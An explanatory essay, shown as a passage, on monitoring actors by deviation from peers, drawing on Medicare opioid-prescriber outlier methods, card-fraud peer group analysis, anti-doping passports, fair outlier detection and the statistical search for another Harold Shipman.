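# Monitoring by comparison with peers: how legitimate but unusual actors get flagged

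## What it means to monitor actors by how far they differ from their peers

Peer comparison is a way of looking for misconduct when nobody can inspect everything. An institution measures the same thing about every doctor, biller, bank customer or online account it oversees, then looks more closely at those whose figures differ most from the rest. Statisticians have applied the method to family doctors' death rates. Medicare, the US public insurance program that mainly covers older people, uses it to send letters to heavy prescribers of opioids. Software developers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The method finds some wrongdoers, but it also flags people whose work is unusual for good reasons.

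In September 2019, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, held a telephone session to ask doctors how it should identify "outlier prescribers" of opioids. CMS's *Opioids* (2019), the transcript, records a doctor from Greensboro, North Carolina, who is a physiatrist, a specialist in physical medicine and rehabilitation, but works in pain management. Many of his patients are in their 70s, 80s and 90s, and surgeons consider them too old to operate on. He said he was at least two to three standard deviations from a normal physiatrist. Some years earlier, a professional organization had urged its members to change the specialty under which Medicare lists them. Listed under interventional pain management, he was "not as much of an outlier" because the listing determines which doctors he is compared with, regardless of how well he treats his patients.

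Those doctors are his *peer group*, the actors with whom a monitor compares a given actor. (An actor can be a person, a firm, an account or a program.) The *baseline* is the record of behavior that the monitor treats as normal, drawn from either the peer group or the actor's own past. An *outlier* is an actor or action beyond a chosen limit on a chosen measure, whether or not anyone has done anything wrong. A *flag* is a signal that an actor or action has crossed that limit. If investigation shows that the behavior was legitimate, the flag was a *false alarm*. The Greensboro doctor's defense rests on his *case mix*, the kinds of patients, customers or tasks that an actor handles. If the defense is sound, he is a *legitimately unusual actor*, meaning that his behavior is rare among his peers but right for the work he does.

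The usual yardstick is the *z-score*, the distance from the group's average counted in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely the group's figures spread around their average. In symbols,

z = (actor's figure − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the physiatrists in one state write an average of 30 opioid prescriptions per 100 patients, with a standard deviation of 20. A doctor who writes 80 has a z-score of (80 − 30) / 20 = 2.5. If pain specialists in the same state average 70, again with a standard deviation of 20, the same doctor's z-score among them is 0.5. A monitor that flags z-scores above 2 would flag this doctor among physiatrists but not among pain specialists.

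### Deviation and conduct

A *deviation-based monitor* flags an actor because its behavior differs from that of a reference group or from its own past behavior. A *conduct-based rule* tests whether a specific act is forbidden or harmful, however common the act is. Computer security has long used this distinction. COAST's *Intrusion Classification*, a 1999 web page from a security research group at Purdue University, separates "misuse" intrusions from "anomaly" intrusions. Misuse intrusions are known attacks, which a program can catch by watching for certain actions on certain objects, such as an attempt to create a setuid file (a program file that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it). Anomaly intrusions have no fixed pattern and can be detected only as departures from a profile of normal use. In both cases, someone must first write a security policy stating what the system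 allows, because intrusions are defined relative to that policy.

At the CMS session, the director of a pain service in Wisconsin argued for a conduct-based rule. He doubted that dose limits should vary much by specialty, arguing that a patient's opioid receptors are the same in a pain clinic as in a family practice and that the risk of death rises with the dose. He wanted CMS to accept the maximum doses in the guideline of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Later in the call he added that family doctors who devote themselves to pain may appear as outliers when compared with their peers, even though they practice well within that guideline.

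A fixed limit can also be wrong for an unusual patient, just as a peer average can be wrong for an unusual doctor. A pain practitioner from the Atlanta area said he had seen dozens of patients whose doctors, citing the CDC guideline, forced down opioid doses that had been stable for years. But a doctor accused of exceeding a fixed limit can dispute whether the limit is right and whether he exceeded it, while a doctor flagged by a monitor also has to argue about other doctors' patients.

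### Why institutions measure deviation

Conduct-based rules and statistical models that learn from past cases both require somebody to know in advance what the misconduct looks like. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, explain that such models need examples of both fraudulent and honest records, need confidence that the examples are labeled correctly, and can find only types of fraud that have already occurred. The labels are often doubtful, because a fraud that nobody noticed goes into the data as an honest transaction. Labeling also takes a lot of work, because an expert usually has to do it by hand, and Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, point out that examples covering every kind of abnormal behavior are harder to obtain than examples of normal behavior. New kinds of abnormal behavior keep appearing, and no examples of these exist.

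Outlier methods don't require the analyst to say what the wrongdoing is. The analyst models normal behavior and looks for whatever departs from it most. The institution has often already collected the data for another purpose, such as paying claims. *Opioid prescribing patterns among medical providers in the United States, 2003-17* used the records of a single private insurer, which covered an average of 669,495 providers a year. No regulator could inspect that many providers, but it could use a computer to score them all and send inspectors to those with the highest scores.

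In the same records, just 1% of providers prescribed 49% of the opioid doses in 2017. On average, they prescribed almost 1,000 times as much as the 1% in the middle of the ranking. When prescribing is this concentrated, some doctors will be far above the average every year, whether or not any of them is doing wrong, so the top of such a list needs careful reading.

Normal behavior is also hard to define. Chandola and colleagues note that a definition has to cover every legitimate way of behaving, that normal behavior changes over time, and that people with something to hide adapt until they look ordinary. Methods that learn without labels also assume that normal cases far outnumber abnormal ones, and Chandola and colleagues warn that these methods produce many false alarms when that assumption is false.

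### Four combinations and two errors

Whether behavior is usual and whether it is legitimate are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Usual among peers | Unusual among peers |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | A family doctor with a typical mix of patients | A pain doctor listed as a physiatrist |
| **Illegitimate** | A billing trick that most of a specialty uses | A clinic that sells opioid prescriptions to anyone who pays |

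A deviation-based monitor sorts actors by how far they differ from their peers, but the institution wants to know which ones are engaged in misconduct. The two sortings agree only if nearly every actor is either legitimate and typical or unusual and engaged in misconduct. Each legitimate but unusual actor is a potential false alarm, and the monitor will probably miss misconduct by actors who resemble their peers.

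Many unusual actors can be legitimate, and many malicious ones can look normal. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, collected examples from computer networks, where engineers had for years built detectors on the premise that attacks look abnormal. A 1990 study of the network in a university computer science department found several anomalies, none of them malicious. One came from a new network protocol and another from a graduate student's project. In 2005, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot sorted the anomalies their method could detect into eight classes, only four of which were even potentially malicious. The rest included equipment outages and flash crowds, which are sudden rushes of ordinary visitors to a popular site.

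Gates and Taylor found the opposite problem in scanning, in which a remote machine tries one address after another in search of a way in. On an arbitrarily chosen day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 remote machines each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. Together they made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. If scanning counts as hostile, hostile traffic was normal there, and a detector that took its baseline from that day's record would have classified it as normal. Gates and Taylor half-jokingly suggest that it might be time to detect legitimate traffic as the anomaly.

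Medicine has a disputed example of a fault shared by a whole peer group. The Wisconsin pain director told CMS that long-term opioid treatment brings too little benefit for a patient to notice, and he expected the profession to come to regard it as inappropriate except at the end of life. Other doctors on the call disagreed, citing patients who could work or live independently because of the drugs. If he was right, the fault lay in ordinary practice, and comparing prescribers with one another could not have exposed it.

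The *base rate* is the share of monitored actors who commit misconduct, or of monitored actions that are misconduct. *Precision* is the share of flags that point to real misconduct. A monitor can have high precision and still miss most misconduct if most of it differs little from the average.

### Lead, evidence or definition

Institutions put deviation to three different uses, often without saying which one they have in mind.

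An actor's difference from its peers can serve as a lead for inquiry. Bolton and Hand treat it this way because statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud. In their view, the analysis should produce a "suspicion score" that investigators use to decide where to look. This use requires only that misconduct be more frequent among flagged actors than among the rest, by enough to justify the effort of investigating, and that someone investigate before the actor faces any consequences.

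Deviation can also serve as evidence of wrongdoing, and then the assumption is heavier. By the ordinary rule for updating a probability,

odds of misconduct after a flag = odds before × (chance of a flag if guilty / chance of a flag if innocent).

A flag can serve as a lead if the fraction in brackets exceeds 1 across the monitored population as a whole. It is evidence against a particular doctor only if the fraction exceeds 1 for a doctor with that doctor's patients. Among physiatrists, a pain practice will almost always cross the limit whether it is honest or corrupt. The fraction is then close to 1, and the flag provides almost no evidence of corruption, however large the z-score.

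Deviation from peers can also be the definition of wrongdoing, so that a doctor commits an offense by prescribing far more than their peers. This assumes that the peers' behavior is the correct standard. On paper, it eliminates false alarms, because once a doctor is found to deviate, there is nothing left to investigate. If an agency forbade doctors to exceed the 95th percentile of prescribing in their specialty, about 5% would be in breach every year, even if they all halved their prescribing. Few institutions adopt this definition openly, but Gates and Taylor think that network security researchers slid into it by treating "anomalous" and "malicious" as the same idea, while acknowledging in passing that they differ.

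The US law behind the 2019 telephone session shows how easily one use of peer comparison can turn into another. The SUPPORT Act of 2018 required CMS to set thresholds by specialty and geographic area, notify prescribers who were outliers compared with their peers, and point them to prescribing guidelines. The CMS official who presented the plan reminded callers that a statistical outlier "may not signify inappropriate opioid prescribing". That reminder treated an outlier as a lead, but the plan included only a letter and no inquiry. The practitioner from Atlanta predicted that doctors would take any such letter as punishment, whatever CMS intended. The Greensboro doctor wanted a physician to review each case before a letter went out, and conceded that this would take time and money.

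Comparing actors with their peers can produce useful leads for investigators. A caller from West Virginia University described a rule that the state's board of pharmacy applies to all specialties alike. It uses five measures, including the total opioid dose a doctor prescribes and the number of patients who receive an opioid together with a benzodiazepine, a class of sedatives. A doctor at the 95th percentile on four of the five counts as an outlier. In a trial on 15 physicians, the caller said, 11 turned out to be under indictment or to have had their practices closed. That proportion is striking, but the caller's spoken summary left out how the board chose the 15. If the authorities had pursued the 11 because of their prescribing volume, the result is partly circular, since the rule also measures volume. For the other four, it matters whether the state treats the flag as a reason to investigate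 or as proof of wrongdoing.

### A signal asks for an explanation

A useful account of what an institution can and cannot learn from a flag comes from manufacturing. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Laboratories, worked out how a factory should respond when its products vary. Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001), writing in *The Lancet*, brought his ideas to British health care with an example in which one of them signed his name five times. The signatures differ slightly, but there is no point in looking for a separate reason for each difference. This is *common-cause variation*, which belongs to the process itself, and he can reduce it only by changing how he writes all his signatures. A sixth signature looks plainly different because a co-author forged it. This is *special-cause variation*, which comes from outside the process, and the remedy is to find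 and address the particular cause.

Shewhart's control chart is a tool for telling common variation from special causes. It has a line at the average and a limit on either side, by convention three standard deviations away. (The standard deviation here measures how much a process varies over time, so it is not quite the same as the one in a z-score.) A point outside the limits suggests a special cause. People who use the chart can mistakenly look for a special cause where only common variation exists, or dismiss a special cause as common variation. Moving the limits makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely, so no setting eliminates both.

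The chart does not identify the special cause. For a hospital with too many deaths, Mohammed and colleagues would examine the data collection, the case mix, the facilities and the quality of care. When some general practices in Birmingham reported far more heart disease than others, they gave double counting of patients as one possible explanation. A special cause can also be something to copy. Among eight hospitals treating broken hips in East Anglia, one had a death rate below the lower limit, and it had a well-organized team that assessed patients and operated early. Murder is "just one of an infinite number of special causes", so the term also covers the case of Harold Shipman, the English family doctor who murdered his patients.

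In Mohammed and colleagues' data on infant heart surgery, one hospital's death rate was above the upper limit in 1984–87 and below the lower limit from 1988 on. They suggest that the hospital may have improved remarkably or may have begun to treat a different mix of patients. Either change would produce the same points on the chart, so the signal alone doesn't show which one occurred.

Staying within the limits doesn't show that an actor performs well, either. Death rates at nine neonatal units ranged from 15% to 28%, and all nine fell within the limits. Mohammed and colleagues saw no grounds for singling out any unit and looked for improvement in how all of them gave care. Their reasoning depends on the nine units being examples of one process, as the five signatures were. A pain doctor charted among physiatrists does a different job from the others, and that difference may be the only special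 cause of his unusual results.

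## Choosing whom to compare: specialists inside a broad peer group

Someone has to decide who counts as a peer before a monitor can compute a z-score. Institutions tend to use categories they already have on file, as Medicare did in its first study of heavy prescribers of Schedule II drugs. These are the most tightly controlled drugs US doctors may prescribe, and they include oxycodone and fentanyl. The study covered 2011 to 2013, and CMS described the method in a note to the prescribers concerned.

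CMS took the prescription records of Part D, Medicare's drug coverage, and kept prescribers with more than 100 records or more than $100,000 in costs for Schedule II drugs in a year. It counted each prescriber's Schedule II prescriptions, then recounted them as 30-day supplies, so that a 90-day prescription counted as three. It identified each prescriber's specialty by their primary code in the national registry of health care providers, and compared prescribers who shared a code, both within each state and nationally. The two counts and two areas gave four limits for each prescriber, which CMS calculated with a standard formula for extreme values. It singled out those who were potential outliers two years in a row.

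CMS excluded from the study any prescriber who was the only member of a specialty in their state. It also excluded prescribers associated with group practices or other facilities where several people prescribe, because it could not attribute those records to one person. Both exclusions avoid bad comparisons, but the first also means that the study could not find misconduct by a state's only specialist in a field.

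The two-year rule protects a doctor who has one odd year, but not a pain doctor listed as a physiatrist, who will stand out every year. CMS conceded that patients' health or "the special nature of your practice" might explain high numbers. It also gave a telephone number for doctors who believed that someone was forging their prescriptions, which could make an innocent doctor an outlier.

### What counts as a specialty, and where

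CMS had to choose peer groups again after the SUPPORT Act called for thresholds by specialty and geographic area. In *Questions to Facilitate Stakeholder Consultation*, the slides for the 2019 telephone session, CMS asked clinicians how to define a medical specialty so that comparisons would mean something to the people receiving them. It also asked what to do about nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who prescribe but have "limited ability to designate a medical specialty." For geographic area, it asked whether to use the state, since state law determines what nurse practitioners may do, or something smaller, such as urban, rural and frontier districts.

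The answers, which CMS published in its transcript, exposed faults in the specialty codes. A representative of the American Academy of Hospice and Palliative Medicine said that some doctors spend half their time on palliative care but have enrolled in Medicare as primary care doctors. Others could enroll under the palliative code without showing that they practice palliative care. A dishonest doctor could therefore hide heavy prescribing by choosing a specialty where it is normal. A neurologist who had opened a pain clinic 25 years earlier said she had found no way to add pain management to her listing. Neurologists had no fellowship in pain management when she trained.

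The Atlanta pain practitioner proposed that CMS ask each nurse practitioner whether they worked in a pain clinic, a cancer center or a family practice, though he admitted that this would be a huge task. He also wanted to know where people practiced. Around Atlanta, he said, few primary care doctors still prescribed opioids because they sent patients who might need them to pain specialists, while rural doctors had few specialists nearby. Two family doctors with the same code may therefore have quite different jobs. A pharmacist from Texas suggested grouping clinicians by the age of their patients, which would separate out those who mainly treat older people.

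Each suggestion would split the peer group further. A family doctor from West Virginia wanted CMS to recognize that opioid deaths cluster in certain parts of his state, but he acknowledged that dividing the map too finely might leave too little data to analyze.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much harm a single broad peer group can do. Suppose a monitor compares 1,000 honest pain doctors on the percentage of their prescriptions that are for opioids. The 950 who treat general pain average 40%, and the 50 who treat cancer pain average 75%. Within each group, the percentages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

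The pooled average is 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 75 = 41.75. The pooled variance (the square of the standard deviation) has two parts, the spread within each set and the gap between their averages:

10² + 0.95 × 0.05 × (75 − 40)² ≈ 158.

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of 158, about 12.6, so a limit of two standard deviations above the average falls at about 66.9%. The average cancer-pain doctor's figure is above that limit, so the monitor flags about 79% of cancer-pain doctors, compared with about 0.4% of general pain doctors.

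| | One group, limit 66.9% | Two groups, limits 60% and 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 950 general pain doctors | about 3 flags | about 22 flags |
| 50 cancer-pain doctors | about 40 flags | about 1 flag |

When all the doctors are compared as one group, more than nine in ten flags fall on cancer-pain doctors, who make up 5% of the total. Including them also increases the standard deviation, which raises the limit for everyone else. A general pain doctor at 65% is not flagged, despite being two and a half standard deviations above the mean for doctors who do the same work. If one of the 950 general pain doctors were selling prescriptions, using the broad group would make that harder to detect.

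Separating the two sets solves both problems in this example because the right dividing line is given. A real institution has to find that line itself, and it may not have recorded which doctors treat cancer. It could also adjust each doctor's figure for the patients they see, but that requires data about those patients.

### The cost of narrower groups

Smaller groups can make an outlier mathematically impossible. In a group of *n* doctors that includes the doctor under examination, no z-score can exceed (*n* − 1)/√*n*. Suppose two of three doctors write no opioid prescriptions and the third writes *x*. The average is *x*/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.58*x*, so the third doctor's z-score is 1.15 whatever the value of *x*. An extreme figure moves the average closer to it and increases the standard deviation. The maximum z-score exceeds 2 only in groups of six or more, so a monitor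 with a limit of two standard deviations can never flag anybody in a group of five. It exceeds 3 only in groups of eleven or more.

Groups that small are common. Thomo, Koja and Elezi (2026), in *A Multi-Indicator Concentration Index for Primary-Care Reimbursement Analytics*, scored 335 Albanian doctors by comparing each with the median of their own primary-care center. (The median is the middle value, and one extreme value moves it much less than it would move the average.) Half of the 30 centers had fewer than five doctors. Two had only one doctor, whose own value was therefore the median. Those two doctors scored zero on all seven measures that used the center for comparison, and would have done so whatever they prescribed.

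In centers with two or three doctors, the median depends heavily on each doctor's habits, and someone can look extreme merely because a colleague sees few patients. Thomo and colleagues tested this by comparing the 44 doctors in the smallest centers with the pooled median of that group. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved by a median of 12.5 points. The overall ranking of all 335 doctors barely changed, but two of the six with the highest scores dropped out of the top six. That may be tolerable for a payer that wants a rough order in which to read files, but it is harder to defend if being in the top six has consequences.

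Pooling small groups makes them large enough for comparison but again mixes people who do different jobs. Medicare avoids this by leaving out lone specialists, but they then need some other form of oversight.

### Letting the data choose the peers

When job titles are missing or wrong, a program can group people by their behavior instead. Given the 1,000 doctors in the example, a clustering program, which groups similar records, might well find the cancer-pain doctors without any information about cancer. But suppose that 30 corrupt clinics each write 90% of their prescriptions for opioids. The program might put them in a group of their own, and each clinic would then have a z-score near zero. The program can't distinguish a legitimate specialty from a racket using prescribing figures alone, so someone has to examine each cluster and find out why it exists.

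Banks face the same choice, but cardholders have no registered specialty to group them by. In 2001, Bolton and Hand proposed *peer group analysis*, which finds peers from past behavior. Weston, Adams and colleagues applied it to credit card accounts in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis* (2007), using data from British banks.

For each account, they summarized spending over successive periods by the average amount, the number of transactions and how widely the purchases were spread over 16 kinds of merchant and cash machines. They divided the training data into eight periods, which gave 24 numbers per account, and looked for the accounts whose numbers were closest. Every midnight, the program summarized the previous seven days for the target account and for the 100 closest accounts that had been active. It then measured how far the target had moved from the others, using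 the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √[(*y* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*y* − *μ*)].

Here *y* holds the target's three figures, *μ* the peers' averages, and *C* how much the peers' figures vary and tend to rise and fall together. With a single measure, the distance is the size of the z-score. The program flagged the account if the distance exceeded a chosen limit.

An account can be highly unusual among the bank's accounts and still pass, as long as the accounts that used to resemble it still do. Comparing an account with its peers also allows for changes that affect everyone. If spending jumps before a holiday, comparing the account with its own quiet autumn would raise an alarm, but its peers' spending would have jumped too.

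Weston and colleagues tested the method on about 4,000 accounts, 6% of which had fraud in the final month. To check whether small peer groups added anything, they also ran it with all the other accounts as a single group. Using small groups did reveal frauds that were not outliers among all the accounts. But the test favored the method, because every account had more than 80 transactions and three fraud-free months for the program to learn from.

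Several defrauded accounts in one peer group can widen its spread until another fraud looks ordinary, or shift its average so far that an honest account looks odd. The remedy in the study was to check each peer against its own peers and keep only the 75% that fitted best. This helps when fraud affects a few accounts that used to be normal, but it would not help with the 30 corrupt clinics, since each would fit perfectly with the other 29.

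Some accounts have no good peers. Weston and colleagues proposed measuring how closely an account's peers had followed it in the past, and acknowledged that the method might not work for every account. A bank that uses this measure can decline to score an account whose peers are poor. Systems that must score every account rarely make this exception for legitimate but unusual actors.

### An actor's own past

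The obvious baseline for an actor without peers is its own history. Bolton and Hand give the example of customers who keep one card for petrol and another for the supermarket. A television bought with the petrol card would be suspicious for them, though unremarkable for most people. By the same logic, a family doctor whose prescribing tripled in a month would be flagged, but a pain doctor who has prescribed heavily for 20 years would not.

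Honest behavior also changes. The family doctor may have taken over a colleague's hospice patients. Bolton and Hand recommend updating the baseline because legitimate customers gradually change their habits, but a baseline that adjusts to every change will also adjust to a fraud that grows slowly. They mention a proposal from telephone fraud detection to leave highly suspicious behavior out of the updates. This keeps a sudden fraud from altering the baseline, but it also means that if an honest customer's behavior changes abruptly, the new behavior will never count as normal.

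Sport has a developed version of this approach in the World Anti-Doping Agency's Athlete Biological Passport, a record of an athlete's test results over the years. Its blood module tracks hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the share of red blood cells that are young. Transfusions and the hormone EPO disturb these values, and the effect can remain after the drug is undetectable. Healthy athletes differ so much from one another that a single limit loose enough for all of them would let many dopers through.

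The passport starts with limits drawn from a population of athletes and replaces them step by step with limits for the individual. A simplified version shows how. Suppose, with invented numbers, that athletes average *m* = 150 grams of hemoglobin per liter of blood, with a standard deviation of *b* = 10 between athletes and *w* = 5 between samples from the same athlete. After *n* samples averaging *x*, the best estimate of the athlete's usual level is

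(*m*/*b*² + *nx*/*w*²) / (1/*b*² + *n*/*w*²).

Before the first sample, the range that should contain 99% of clean readings is about 121 to 179. After five samples averaging 140, the estimate is 140.5 and the range has narrowed to about 126 to 155. A reading of 165 would therefore be flagged on the sixth test but not on the first.

A flagged profile goes, without the athlete's name, to experts who consider other explanations, such as illness or training at altitude. A case can proceed only if three experts all agree that doping is highly likely, and they review the file again after the athlete has had a chance to explain. This is the physician review that the Greensboro doctor asked CMS for. Anti-doping bodies can do it because they monitor far fewer people than Medicare does.

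The passport detects change, so it is weak against an athlete who doped before the first sample and has kept doping at the same level. In the simplified model, five doped samples averaging 160 would produce a range of about 145 to 174. Continued doping at that level would pass, but if the athlete stopped and fell back to a natural level of 143, the clean sample would be flagged. Comparing a clinic with its own past would likewise miss one that has sold prescriptions since it opened. Peer limits and personal limits miss different offenders, which is a reason to use both, although each additional test also brings more false alarms.

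### Do small groups attract more flags?

Computer scientists have studied a form of the cancer-pain problem in which groups are defined by race, sex or age. Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) point out in *FairOD* that outlier detectors look for rare records, and members of a minority are rare by definition. As they shrank one of two groups in a simulation, its members' outlier scores rose and the detector flagged a larger proportion of them. Hiding the group label from the detector does not solve this, because other data, such as a zip code, partly reveal it.

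An auditor who checks one trait at a time may not notice that a detector singles out people with certain combinations of traits. Davidson and Ravi, in *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection* (2020), give an example of eight people, four of whom a detector has flagged. Half of the flagged people are women and half are married, exactly as in the whole set. Yet the detector has flagged every married man and every unmarried woman, and nobody else. With *m* yes-or-no traits there are 2ᵐ − 1 combinations of traits to check, which is more than a thousand for ten traits.

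Davidson and Ravi audit a detector by searching for a description, in terms of protected traits, that fits the flagged people and few others. In one version, the description must fit everyone the detector flagged and at most as many unflagged people. If such a description exists, anyone it fits is at least as likely as not to be flagged, and they call the result unfair. A looser version lets the description miss some flagged people. A human expert sets the tolerances and judges whether the description points to a real injustice.

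The same search could find a missing peer group. In the worked example, "treats cancer pain" describes about 40 of the 43 flagged doctors and only 10 of the 957 others. An agency that ran the search on its list of flags would have good reason to split the group, if it had recorded which doctors treat cancer pain. But if the agency searches many traits and has few flags, some description is likely to fit by chance.

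To correct this imbalance, Shekhar and colleagues designed their detector, FairOD, to flag the same proportion of each group. They note that flagging people at random would also achieve this, but would find no more misconduct than chance. They therefore also designed FairOD to preserve the order in which an ordinary detector ranks people within each group.

The ordinary detector here is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to rebuild it. Records that it rebuilds badly count as outliers. FairOD adds two penalties to the training, one for any correlation between scores and group membership and another for disturbing the ranking within groups. On six datasets, its flag rates were on average nine times closer to equality than the ordinary detector's, by Shekhar and colleagues' measure, and its accuracy was comparable. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) reports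 a similar tradeoff for FairLOF, a modified version of a popular detector that compares each record with its nearest neighbors. FairLOF's results were much fairer, with a small loss in detection quality.

A simpler way to equalize flag rates is to rank each group separately and flag the same top fraction of each. Shekhar and colleagues reject this method because the detector would have to use a person's race or sex when making the decision, which is illegal in many settings. That objection does not apply to medical specialties. Medicare's separate limits for each specialty are close to this method, and a regulator that knows the right specialties has little need for the more elaborate one.

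Equal flag rates make sense only if misconduct is about equally common in each group. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 doctors, with 40 cheats in the first and 10 in the second, and a detector ranks every cheat above every honest doctor. Investigating the 50 highest-ranked doctors would catch every cheat. Equal flag rates would instead assign 25 investigations to each group, missing 15 cheats in the first and investigating 15 honest doctors in the second. But nobody knows the true rates of misconduct beforehand, and estimates from past investigations may only reflect whom investigators chose to look at.

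Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, tested FairOD and three ordinary detectors on simulated people, so that they knew who the true offenders were. They began with two groups of equal size and equal base rates. When they shrank one group, two of the ordinary detectors flagged its members too often. The third, a nearest-neighbor detector, flagged them too rarely when the offenders resembled one another. As the group thinned out, its offenders blended in with its honest members, and the flags shifted to honest members of the larger group. A small group can thus get too many flags or too few, depending on the detector. FairOD handled the difference in size well.

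A fairer system need not be less accurate, either. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) compared programs that detect abnormal tissue in brain scans. All of them marked normal tissue as abnormal more often in older people, but the most accurate programs were among the least biased.

FairOD did worse when Ding and colleagues removed offenders from one group, which made the base rates differ. Like the other three detectors, it flagged that group more than its remaining offenders justified, and precision fell there. It also did worse when the altered group broke up into many small subgroups, each resembling the other group in some respects. FairOD kept the overall flag rates fairly even, but honest members of the fragmented group still received more false alarms. Similarly, a regulator could equalize flag rates between family doctors and surgeons, while the family doctors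 who look after nursing homes still received most of their specialty's flags.

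## Adjusting for caseload: the search for another Harold Shipman

An agency can adjust each doctor's figure for the patients that doctor looks after instead of splitting the peer group. Britain tried this in the hope of detecting murder. In January 2000 a court convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, of murdering 15 of his patients. A public inquiry then produced six reports on his crimes and on the systems that had failed to expose them. By early 2004 the inquiry had confirmed 215 killings and judged another 45 probable (Spiegelhalter and Best, *Shipman's statistical legacy*, 2004). Most of the victims were older women.

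Richard Baker, a professor whom the Chief Medical Officer had asked to review Shipman's practice, came close to that total with a simple calculation alone. He counted the death certificates Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his practice, then subtracted the number he expected based on those signed by other local family doctors. By 1998, the excess among patients aged 65 or over was 175 women and 49 men. A year after Baker's report, the inquiry confirmed almost exactly that many victims in that age group.

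Spiegelhalter and Best describe a chart of the same figures that could in theory have identified Shipman at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. But no one then compiled death rates for individual family doctors. Baker also knew which doctor to examine, whereas a monitor would have had to pick Shipman out from about 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, some of whom had many patients die because they specialized in caring for dying people at home.

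### Expected deaths and the cumulative sum chart

The Shipman Inquiry commissioned researchers at Imperial College London to find out whether routine monitoring could work. Such monitoring starts with an estimate of how many patients on a doctor's list would die at ordinary death rates.

| Age | Patients | Usual deaths per 1,000 a year | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 1,600 | 2 | 3.2 |
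| 65 to 74 | 240 | 20 | 4.8 |
| 75 and over | 160 | 75 | 12.0 |

If 29 patients die in a year when 20 deaths were expected, the excess is 9. The *standardized mortality ratio*, 100 times the observed deaths divided by the expected deaths, is 145.

Baker added up the excess year after year. The running total estimates how many deaths need explaining, but it makes a poor alarm because it drifts by chance, and several years with fewer deaths than expected could offset later murders and hide them. Spiegelhalter and Best also warn that even a doctor who performs as expected will look odd if someone tests the figures often enough. The *cumulative sum chart*, which adapts methods that engineers developed for weapons factories in the Second World War, deals with both problems.

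The analyst first turns each year's excess into a z-score, by dividing it by the standard deviation of yearly deaths. The year then receives a score,

score = *k*(*z* − *k*/2),

where *k* is the size of the increase, in standard deviations, that the chart is meant to detect. This is the logarithm of a ratio. It compares how likely such a year would be if the doctor's death rate had risen by *k* standard deviations with how likely it would be if the rate were normal. The analyst adds the score to the chart's previous value and replaces any total below zero with zero, so that no doctor can build up credit. The chart signals when its value passes a fixed threshold.

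Here are six years for the doctor with 20 expected deaths, using a standard deviation of 5, *k* = 2 and a threshold of 3.

| Year | Deaths | Running excess | z | Score | Chart value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 2 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 | −0.4 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 29 | 15 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 28 | 23 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 29 | 32 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

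The chart signals in the sixth year, although no single year reached two standard deviations above expectation. With *k* = 4, every score in the series would be negative and the chart would stay at zero, so a chart designed for large increases would not detect this moderate one, however long it lasted.

Health services still use charts of this kind. English hospitals have received monthly mortality alerts from them since 2007, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. NHS England's *Annex 4* describes one for maternity units, with thresholds based on a doubling of the national rate of adverse events. NHS England resets this chart after the more serious of its two signals so that the chart can respond quickly to a further rise.

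### The pilot: Shipman and 32 others

Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003) describes how the Imperial team calculated death rates for individual family doctors. The team linked deaths in the national register from 1993 to 1999 to doctors' patient lists in five English health authorities. The records were so poor that the team had to leave out most of the doctors in those areas, which left 1,009.

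*Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) reported that 33 of the 1,009 doctors crossed a threshold designed to detect an increase of two standard deviations, with an estimated 97% rate of successful detection. Shipman was one of the 33 but not the most extreme, although he murdered at least 142 people during the period.

A stricter setting, designed to detect an increase of four standard deviations, flagged 12 doctors, again including Shipman. According to a witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, set up after the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester, his signal came about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. The signal came much later than the theoretical date of 1985, partly because the linked records began only in 1993. The pilot also counted all deaths among a doctor's patients, whereas Baker had concentrated on deaths at home and in the practice, where Shipman's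 killings stood out more.

According to the statement, the signal alone would also not have shown that Shipman was a murderer. Everyone already knew this at the time of the pilot, so it could show that his figures were unusual, but not that an investigator using them in 1997 would have recognized the cause.

Aylin and colleagues thought that most of the other 32 signals were probably due to poor data and to patients in nursing homes or hospices. The inquiry passed on only the names of the 11 doctors who, like Shipman, had crossed the stricter threshold. For the other 21, the explanation was plausible but unconfirmed.

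### What investigators found

Five of the 11 doctors worked in West Sussex, in southern England. Billett, Kendall and Old (2005), in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, examined the year in which each doctor's chart had crossed the threshold. The Imperial team had used three broad age bands and had been unable to adjust for sex, so Billett and colleagues first improved the adjustment by using five-year age bands and separate death rates for men and women.

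All five doctors still had far more deaths than expected, with standardized mortality ratios from 145 to 239, compared with a West Sussex average of 100. The doctor with the highest ratio had 50 patients die in a year when about 21 deaths would have been normal.

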